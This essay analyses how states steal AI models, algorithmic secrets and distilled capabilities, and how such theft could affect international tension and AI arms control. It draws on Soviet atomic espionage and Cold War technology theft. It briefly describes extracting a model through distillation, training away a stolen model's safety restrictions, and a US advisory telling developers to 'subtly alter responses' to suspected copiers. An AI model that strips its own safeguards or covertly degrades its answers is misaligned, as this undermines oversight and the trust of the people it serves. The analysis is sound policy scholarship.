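# AI theft between states: its effects on international tension and AI arms control

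## What AI theft between states means and what arms control requires

AI theft between states is the theft of one country's artificial intelligence by another country's government, or by firms or hackers with some tie to that government. The thief may copy a finished model, learn the unpublished methods behind it, or train an imitation on its answers. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, which produce most frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). In 2026 American agencies accused Chinese firms of large-scale copying, and a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusation.

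Besides causing commercial losses, AI theft between states could make arms control harder. Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the development, possession or use of a military capability, and some researchers hope rival powers will use it to limit the most dangerous AI. A state that can steal a forbidden model does not have to build one, and a state that has just lost a model to a rival may not want to sign an agreement with it. But theft may not rule out an agreement, since governments have signed treaties with countries they knew were spying on them.

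### What a thief can take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. A thief has to reach the servers that hold the file, by hacking or with an insider's help, and get it out unnoticed, which Toner considers difficult but possible. A successful thief gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can then alter the model, for instance by training away its safety restrictions.

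Running a model takes processors, though far fewer than training one. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a thief such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. That is probably right, but an army or intelligence service does not need paying customers. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a US government analysis of models whose weights anyone may download, notes that a rival state with American weights could put the money it saved on training to other uses, run the model for military purposes on its own machines where the developer cannot monitor it, and partly avoid the effect of American chip controls. The same is true of stolen weights.

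A thief without skilled researchers gains less from stolen weights. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how its makers trained it, so the thief does not learn from them how to build the next one. Their value also falls as freely available models catch up. Banerjee's main exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, which could help a lagging country advance quickly.

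Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train a model. Toner points out that one may fit into a single sentence, and researchers carry them in their heads from one employer to the next. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information of this kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, including wiretaps, bribes and planted job candidates. The experts consulted for the study worried most about people revealing secrets, for example through careless talk at a conference or in a conversation that a spy has steered. They also rated some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for a lone amateur with a budget of $1,000, so a theft of this sort does not by itself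 indicate that a state was responsible.

A state that steals AI training methods gains the ability to build better models. If a state had learned, before publication, how to train models on people's ratings of their answers, it would not have gained a working model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain. They estimate that better algorithms increase effective compute roughly threefold a year, where compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. On that average, a state that steals a year's worth of a rival's methods gains about as much as if it had tripled its stock of chips. But a state with very few chips would still gain little, and using the methods also takes data and engineers who understand them. A state short of chips, data and engineers might do better to sell the secret to someone richer.

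Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The copier opens accounts with the company that sells access to the stronger model, sends the model many questions and tasks, and trains its own model on the answers. Nobody has to break in, and the weights never leave the owner's servers. Google researchers introduced the original form of the technique in 2015, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Academics use it too, mostly without objection. American developers' terms of service forbid using it to build a competing product, so doing so is a breach of contract. It is less settled whether this is also theft of trade secrets, although Toner thinks it could be where it lets a firm recreate a competitor's training data.

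Distillation shortens or replaces some stages of development, but it cannot copy a whole model. The copier still needs a base model, the chips to train it, and competent staff, so distillation helps a strong follower much more than a beginner. Its importance is disputed. Toner judged in April 2026 that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that three US agencies later called it the core of six Chinese firms' strategy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that models built this way rest on "fragile foundations" and may prove unreliable, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

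Thieves also target chip designs and training datasets. Chip designs have limited use for a country without access to the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

### Whose act it is

The political meaning of copying an AI model depends on the government's role. An intelligence service may steal the model or order a contractor to do so. A government may knowingly let hackers or firms on its territory steal it. Or a company may copy a competitor's model for its own profit, without its government's involvement.

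Attribution means establishing who carried out a theft or attack and, usually harder, who ordered it. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a hacking group that worked for a private company in Nanjing. According to the American account related in *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the company's clients included China's security ministry and its army. If such a group steals a file, it may be filling an order or gathering stock to sell, and the hacked server won't contain the contract that would show which. Distillation is also hard to attribute. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, describes work in which a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences got the Chinese model Qwen-Max to answer that it was Claude, the American company Anthropic's model. Such an answer suggests that Qwen-Max was derived partly from Claude, but it doesn't show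 who collected Claude's outputs, at whose request, or whether collecting them broke a rule.

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes legal attribution, which makes conduct the state's own, from the forensic work of tracing an operation and the political act of blaming a government. The acts of a state's organs count as its own even when an officer exceeds orders. The acts of private hackers count if they followed the state's instructions or worked under its direction or control. Most courts and scholars read "control" strictly, requiring the state to control the particular operation from start to finish and be able to stop it. A minority would accept general support and coordination as enough for organised groups, but Chen and colleagues think it premature to call that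 the law for cyber operations. Encouraging, funding, sheltering or tolerating hackers is not enough under this rule, and a government does not adopt a theft as its own merely by benefiting from it.

A wronged state may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, only against a state to which it can attribute a wrongful act. A public accusation does not meet that requirement. The American agencies that accused Chinese firms in 2026 wrote only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Even if that is correct, awareness falls well short of direction or control.

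Politicians can judge a state's responsibility for theft by a different standard from the legal one. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) argued that for national security policy, who is to blame can matter more than who did it, and that governments should answer for major attacks from their territory. He proposed a spectrum of state responsibility to replace the choice between guilty and innocent. On that view, a theft that a state tolerated can justify a hostile response, even though it may not legally be the state's act. The accused state can then be correct in denying legal responsibility while the victim is justified, by Healey's standard, in blaming it.

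States may also disagree about proof. In the joint study, the Chinese lawyers held that the accusing state should generally produce the evidence, even in a dispute between governments. Their European colleagues accepted that an accuser should substantiate its claim, but held that the formal burden of proof applies only in courts and similar bodies. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), a group of American and Chinese scholars, found that the two countries' disagreement over public attribution was itself increasingly damaging relations.

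### Spying and stealing

States tolerate a good deal of spying, even when they know who did it. The Berlin think tank interface cites the view that espionage for national security is an "implicitly, if begrudgingly, accepted state practice". Such spying aims to learn what a rival can do: how capable its newest model is, how many chips it has, and whether it has put AI into its weapons. This information does not give a state its rival's AI, which is what theft aims to obtain.

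In AI, the distinction between spying and stealing is clear in some cases and blurred in others. Reading a rival's test results is spying, while copying its model weights is stealing. Learning its algorithmic secrets is both, because a state that knows how a rival trains its models already has the method. An intruder in a laboratory's message system might be estimating the laboratory's progress or copying its training methods. The intrusion would look the same either way, so the victim will tend to assume theft.

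### What an agreement needs

An arms control agreement on AI would need a limit, such as a ban on training models above a certain size or on using AI for certain military tasks. It would also need verification, a way for the parties to check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that verification could be crucial to reaching any agreement, because states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. The checks must also work against states determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks.

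No inspector sees everything at once. The parties need confidence that they would discover cheating before breakout, a rapid move to a forbidden capability before other parties can respond. Put as a condition:

time to reach the capability > time to detect the cheating + time to respond

Suppose that a secret training run would take twelve months, that inspectors would notice it after four, and that the other parties would need six more to react. They could respond two months before the run finished, so the agreement would hold. But suppose the cheating country instead steals the weights of a model that another country trained before the ban. It might get the model running within weeks, and the cheating would be harder to detect because there would be no training run for inspectors to find.

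Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They argue that verification has worked in the past when a weapon was easy to tell from civilian goods and was not part of the ordinary economy. They expect a project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to meet both conditions. Systems closer to today's seem unlikely to meet them, because private companies build frontier models and sell access to them. Verification also involves a transparency-security trade-off, because information that proves compliance can expose a state to attack or theft.

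### How theft could make matters worse or better

Theft could affect international tension, verification and trust, and the incentive to race, and in each case the effect could go either way.

Tension may rise because the victim treats the theft as an attack. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the US House committee on competition with China in April 2026, called Chinese methods of AI theft "inherently escalatory" because at their most extreme they involve substantial support from the national security services. But theft could also calm a frightened rival, since a state that can keep up by stealing has less reason to attack a data centre. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state unable to keep pace with an adversary's arms programme may try to disrupt it, and may even risk war if the adversary seems close to a decisive military advantage.

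Theft can damage verification and trust as well as speed up a breakout. A government that discovers a theft will wonder what else the thief is hiding, and may refuse to let inspectors near its laboratories. But espionage can also provide some of the information that inspectors would. A government with a good source inside a rival's programme does not have to take the rival's declarations on faith, and might sign a treaty that it would otherwise think too risky. For this it needs only information about the programme, not a copy of the model.

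The incentive to race depends on the lead, which is how far one developer is ahead of the next in time or capability. In the *AI 2027* scenario, discussed in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a foreign power obtains the weights of an advanced model, and a sprint to copy and scale the system follows. The scenario is fictional and isn't evidence of how governments would behave, but the fear behind it is plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find lagging behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and that worries about falling behind could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

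Theft can also weaken the case for racing, since a lead is worth less if rivals can steal it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even the first state to build AI as capable as human experts in every field might not gain the dominance that advocates of racing expect. Dominance is even less likely if a rival can steal that AI soon afterwards. After a theft, a government has reason to rebuild its lead quickly if it expects to prevent the next one. If it expects the thefts to continue, it would be paying for faster progress that its rival would also get.

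## Soviet theft of atomic bomb secrets and the failure of international control, 1941-1950

The Soviet Union stole atomic bomb secrets from Britain and the United States throughout the 1940s. In 1946, while the spying went on, the three governments negotiated at the United Nations over a plan to put atomic energy under international control. The talks failed and an arms race followed, so the case bears on whether theft can wreck an arms control agreement.

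### What the spies passed to Moscow

The first important stolen document reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941. In this secret report, British physicists concluded that about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take two or three years. John Cairncross, an Englishman spying for the Soviet Union, passed it on through the Soviet embassy in London, the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The Soviet government did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected that the British had planted the report. When the physicist Igor Kurchatov read it in late 1942, around the time he took charge of a small Soviet bomb project, he judged a bomb much more feasible than he and his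 colleagues had thought.

More valuable material came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, designed its weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived there in 1944 with the British team. He told the Soviets that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which would set off a simply built bomb too early. The Soviets had no means of discovering this themselves because they had no plutonium to study. Fuchs also described the American solution, implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book of that name, he supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions.

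Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the same bomb and of several ways to purify plutonium. David Greenglass, an army machinist, handed over a hand-drawn sketch and notes in mid-1945 (Pruitt, History.com). Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*). Beria suspected his own agents of passing on lies, so having several accounts of one device to compare probably helped him.

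Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. He suggested promising lines of research at meetings, let others do the work, and gained a reputation for scientific intuition. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 followed the American plutonium design. Yulii Khariton, who headed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

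### How much time the theft saved

Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates in Holloway's book, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the American project, so the intelligence would have saved it two or three years. Other estimates are lower. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said one or two years at most, in a conversation related in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* mentions a recent estimate that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets six months to two years.

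Flerov had his profession's reputation to defend. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed credit for the Soviet bomb, and the scientists were angry enough to publish the secret record of their own work. Still, the estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet program are fairly close, and one to three years seems reasonable.

The theft saved that much only because the Soviet Union already had physicists who could use the stolen information. In 1941, before any intelligence had reached them, Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material, close to the British figure.

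The spies could not supply uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough of it. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply through a purchasing trust. A Soviet mission sent to Germany in May 1945 had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in one town. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building his first experimental reactor, about as much time as the lower estimates say all the spies saved. Large deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946, and most of the ore for the early project came from Eastern Europe.

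Espionage also could not provide the factories. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that by 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium and at least 200,000 in construction. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, but his engineers had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and they obtained no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The Soviet Union therefore needed about four years to build a bomb after it obtained a detailed description of the American one.

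American officials did not know how much the Soviets had stolen. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort to build a bomb would probably take 15 to 20 years, and in September 1948 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Gordin notes that none of these forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. He blames the error mainly on the forecasters' failure to account for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of everything else, even in a ruined economy.

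An undetected theft leaves the victim overestimating its lead. Overestimates of the American lead affected policy in 1946. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about AI and other new technologies, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace President Harry Truman's belief in a long American monopoly directly to Groves.

### The spy scandal and the control plan

In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and revealed Soviet spying in Canada. The public did not hear of it for several months, and diplomacy continued. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy, which the General Assembly authorised in January 1946. That month the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee to work out what the United States should propose. His deputy, Dean Acheson, led it with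 David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company.

In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies were operating in Canada and the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have leaked the story. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko suspect that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover leaked it to stop international control, according to *The Nuclear Age* (Bischof, 2010), a review of their book. Neither suspicion has been proven.

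The Acheson-Lilienthal report followed in March. Its main author was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. He and his colleagues assumed that inspection alone could not stop a state from cheating, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and carry out every activity with a military use. States would keep their power plants and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be left helpless if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in phases.

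Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, and Baruch made it tougher. The version he put to the commission on 14 June 1946 added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Its first step was a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months, each would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay.

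Congress passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. It put the American atomic programme under civilian control but barred officials from sharing weapons information with any other country, including Britain and Canada, America's partners in the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the spy stories had increased support for a rival bill that favoured military control. The stories probably also helped to harden the limits on sharing, but many Americans had wanted to keep the secret before they heard about any spies. Despite the ban, Britain built a bomb and tested it in October 1952.

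The Soviet position on inspection softened on paper that autumn. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose all verification. Cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a new proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But these bodies would operate in the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption, and later talks did not break the deadlock.

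### Did espionage sink the plan?

Craig and Radchenko argue that Soviet atomic spying contributed greatly to the failure of international control because it became public in the United States. Once voters knew about the spies, it would have been "political suicide" for Truman to give up the American monopoly under any scheme that relied on trusting Moscow, in the words of a 2009 *Times Higher Education* review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. In their account, the Baruch Plan was never a serious offer.

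The dates only partly support Craig and Radchenko's reading. The Acheson-Lilienthal group finished its generous plan about a month after the scandal broke, and Baruch still built on it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes his rules on punishment as his only major change, a milder reading than theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in surveys from September 1945, before the scandal, about 70 per cent of Americans already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries.

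Other events also hardened American opinion in February and March 1946. The Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington his "Long Telegram" on Soviet hostility, and Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The publicity about the spying probably narrowed Truman's choices and strengthened the officials who wanted tough terms, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the wider quarrel with the Soviet Union.

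Espionage explains less of the failure on the Soviet side. In August 1945, six months before the scandal, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. According to the Wilson Center, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb. If he was right, even the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have failed, whatever the American public knew about spies.

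The negotiators' disagreements were also serious in themselves. The Baruch Plan began with a survey that would have exposed Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages having given up very little. The Soviet Union also had military reasons to refuse. In January 1946 American planners had drawn up a plan for atomic attacks on 17 Soviet cities. The survey presented an early form of the transparency-security trade-off, since it could have added mines and factories to such a list of targets.

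Baruch gave the veto more attention than it deserved. Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which a Security Council vote could neither create nor prevent. The order of disarmament was a harder problem. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

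Craig and Radchenko themselves give more weight to the bomb's power than to espionage. According to Times Higher Education, they argue that neither government could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes.

What Stalin learned from espionage may also have reduced his interest in a deal. He knew from Fuchs that the United States had only a handful of bombs after the war (nine in 1946, according to Carnegie Quarterly), far too few to threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. That made it easier for him to take a hard line. Some American control proposals also offered scientific and technical knowledge as a reward for openness, which the Soviet government needed less because it already had the bomb's design. These effects were secondary, however, because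 Stalin objected to the American monopoly and meant to end it with a bomb of his own.

### Bohr's case against secrecy

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who joined the Anglo-American project as an adviser after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, thought secrecy itself would do harm. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum urging President Franklin Roosevelt to approach the other allies early about controlling the bomb. He later published it in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

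Bohr argued that ordinary safeguards could not prevent an atomic arms race. States would have to open their laboratories, industry and military preparations to one another, and they would do so only if they trusted that everyone would be safer for it. The leading side could start to build that trust by making an offer before it had a weapon. If the Americans waited until the bomb was ready, the same offer would look like "an attempt at coercion", as he put it in a second memorandum in March 1945.

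Roosevelt and Churchill did not tell Stalin about the bomb project, and Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Spies told Stalin about the project anyway, so he learned both the physics and that his allies were hiding the work from him. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, although an official advisory committee had recommended saying more. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in the ten months between Hiroshima and Baruch's speech, the American and Soviet governments did not discuss what the bomb meant for them and talked only about setting up the UN commission.

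Holloway began his research agreeing with Bohr but came to disagree. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway and might have taken an early disclosure as a threat, but that telling Stalin what he already knew might have eased some of the later bitterness. This more modest version of Bohr's argument is persuasive. Secrecy cannot fully explain Soviet spying, which started in 1941, before the Americans had committed to building a bomb. Bohr was right, though, about how a late offer would look. In October 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

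### The Soviet test, Fuchs's confession and the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. By then British and American investigators suspected Fuchs, because codebreakers had found one of his reports in wartime Soviet cables, according to The New York Review of Books. Fuchs signed a confession in London in January 1950. Four days later, on 31 January, Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. Six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says the Fuchs case definitely influenced the second order but leaves open whether it affected the first.

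The theft therefore contributed to the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb in two ways. It brought forward the Soviet atomic test, which pushed Washington towards a bigger weapon, and its exposure then added to the alarm. But without the theft, a Soviet test in 1951 or 1952 would probably have set off the same argument in Washington, with a similar result. American scientists had discussed the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos years before the Soviet test. The theft made the decision come sooner, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

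Stolen information did even less to start the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Fuchs had passed on American ideas for the weapon in 1948, and Soviet physicists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949. Beria did nothing until American newspapers reported Truman's announcement. He then immediately asked for draft decrees, which Stalin signed in late February 1950. Beria explained in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy would have it.

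The designs were largely Soviet. Andrei Sakharov, who had not seen Fuchs's material, devised the bomb tested in August 1953. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a more powerful type that Holloway believes its scientists developed independently. At this stage of the arms race, a public statement by the American president influenced Soviet decisions more than any secret document had.

The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their long-range arsenals until 1972.

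### A bomb design and a copied model

The comparison with AI works best for algorithmic secrets. Like the drawings from Los Alamos, they are of little use without skilled people and large physical resources, which for AI means chips rather than uranium and reactors. Oppenheimer's control plan relied on the fact that a state could not build a bomb without uranium, however much it knew, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article from Los Alamos. A limit on chips might hold back a state that stole training methods in the same way. But Groves's control of uranium only slowed the Soviet Union, and uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful.

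The comparison with atomic secrets fails for model weights because copied weights are already a working model, while the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb from the stolen design. A shortage of chips may limit the thief's use of the model without preventing it. Each Soviet bomb also needed its own plutonium, but stolen weights can be copied at almost no cost to every data centre the thief controls.

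This difference matters for arms control because it affects how much time governments have to negotiate. In 1946 the Soviet Union had the American design but was three years from a bomb. The United States still had a monopoly that it could offer to give up, and the two governments had time to reach an agreement, though they failed to do so. A theft of model weights could leave the victim with no monopoly to trade and no time to negotiate. It would also be harder to undo by treaty, because inspectors could not be sure that a state had erased every copy of a file. In 1946 they could have watched the United States dismantle its few bombs and then guarded the plutonium.

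Zaidi and Dafoe also note that private companies build most AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes. A thief therefore has more targets, and the victim's government has less control over their security. Additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a state has enough to retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. A state that steals one model may therefore fall behind again within months, which gives it a stronger reason to keep stealing than the Soviet Union would have had once it had a secure arsenal.

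Researchers who study the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI tend to treat it as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. Stalin rejected such a proposal, the Baruch Plan, when he had only the drawings of a bomb. A state that already had a copy of its rival's best model would have less to gain from accepting a similar proposal than Stalin did.

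## Soviet theft of Western technology and the arms treaties, 1972-1987

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit long-range nuclear missiles and the defences against them. Over the next fifteen years Soviet intelligence stole Western technology on a far larger scale than it had at Los Alamos. By 1987 the US government knew a great deal about the theft, but it still signed another major arms treaty with the Soviet Union that year.

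### How Moscow chose what to steal

In 1970 the Soviet leadership, worried about its lag in computers and electronics, set up Directorate T, a KGB department, to collect Western science and technology. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. Gus Weiss, who handled technology policy in the White House and took part in some of the events, describes how they worked in *Duping the Soviets*, a 1996 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

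Détente, the easing of relations that produced the 1972 agreements, gave Line X new opportunities to steal technology. The United States and the Soviet Union created joint commissions on subjects such as farming and computers, and Soviet delegations began touring American firms. In one agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

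A few American officials suspected an organised campaign but had only anecdotes as evidence. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the material that Directorate T collected, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents. The French code-named him Farewell and shared the documents, known as the Farewell dossier, with the CIA. The dossier listed more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained over 100 leads for identifying the people those officers had recruited.

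The Pentagon's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how Moscow chose its targets. Weapons designers in twelve industries requested the foreign equipment or documents they needed. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK) compiled these requests into a list, budgeted money for each item and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) or another collector. For example, it budgeted more than $3.5 million for one American torpedo. At the end of each year the industries reported what they had received and how much it had saved them.

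According to these Soviet figures, the collectors brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year, and the material helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year in the early 1980s. But about 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, and many came from conferences and public databases, so much of the collection was legal.

Accounts of the Soviet success rate differ. Weiss writes that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that all the collectors together met about a third of the VPK's list each year. The figures may be compatible, since the second covers more agencies and a single year, and the list grew by about 15 per cent annually.

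### What the copying achieved

The Soviet aviation and radar industries estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years in developing a radar for their own aircraft. Soviet engineers also copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept part of its American product number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense calculated that illegally acquired equipment had helped cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in 1985.

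Both sets of numbers need some caution. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings they reported, although it thought these estimates were conservative. The Pentagon also had a reason to stress the danger, because it was campaigning for stricter export controls. According to Weiss, Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

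Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind in electronics, because its designers had to follow whatever direction Western firms took and each generation of chips was harder to copy than the last. Even so, the theft probably helped Moscow stay in the arms race at a lower cost.

### Expulsions, export controls and faulty goods

The CIA's deputy director toured Europe to warn allied governments about Line X. The resulting expulsions and exposures removed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss says this caused Line X operations in Europe to collapse. In 1983 alone, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet citizens, though not all of them were there to collect technology.

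The United States and its allies also tightened their export rules through COCOM, a committee that had coordinated Western limits on strategic sales to communist countries since 1949. Soviet buyers evaded some of the new rules. After Western governments restricted sales of the pure silicon used in chips, for instance, the buyers kept getting it through middlemen.

The CIA also used the Farewell dossier to deceive the Soviets. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the agency's director, that the CIA supply altered versions of items on the Soviet shopping list, which would look genuine on arrival but fail later. Weiss argued that the plan would work even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. He reports that rigged computer chips got into Soviet military equipment and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor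 factory.

These successes are hard to check, and one looks doubtful. Weiss writes that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected. But according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviet shuttle closely resembled the American one because the Soviets used NASA documents that anyone could obtain. The Soviet shuttle flew successfully without a crew in 1988.

The best-known and least certain story about the operation comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former White House official. Reed wrote that the CIA had tampered with Canadian pipeline software that the KGB was trying to steal. According to him, the software later raised the pressure in a Siberian gas pipeline until it blew up, in the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space.

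Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region at the time, called the claim that the CIA caused the blast "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembered only one gas explosion there that year, in April, and said a government commission had blamed poor construction. Workers had not weighted the pipe down in marshy ground, so it rose to the surface, expanded during the warm day and snapped during the cold night. The pipeline supplied a Soviet city, not Western Europe, and repairs took a day.

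Pchelintsev had his own service's reputation to protect, but the documents do not support Reed's account either. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), from a Washington archive of declassified records, reports that the archive's staff had found no American government document or other primary source on the blast. Weiss mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion, although secrecy rules may have limited what he could publish. The timing also raises doubts. If Reed meant the April explosion, the CIA would have had to alter the software, let the KGB steal it and wait for the Soviets to install it within only about three months of Weiss's proposal. The sabotage programme itself is well attested, but the explosion is an unproven claim by one former official.

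If the story were true, it would show how dangerous such a trick can be. Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, argued in the newspaper's *Farewell Dossier* that the explosion would fit the definition of an act of war and that Moscow might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

### Altered answers to suspected copiers

In September 2026, three American agencies gave AI companies similar advice. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommended that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copier gains less. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations behind this advice groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

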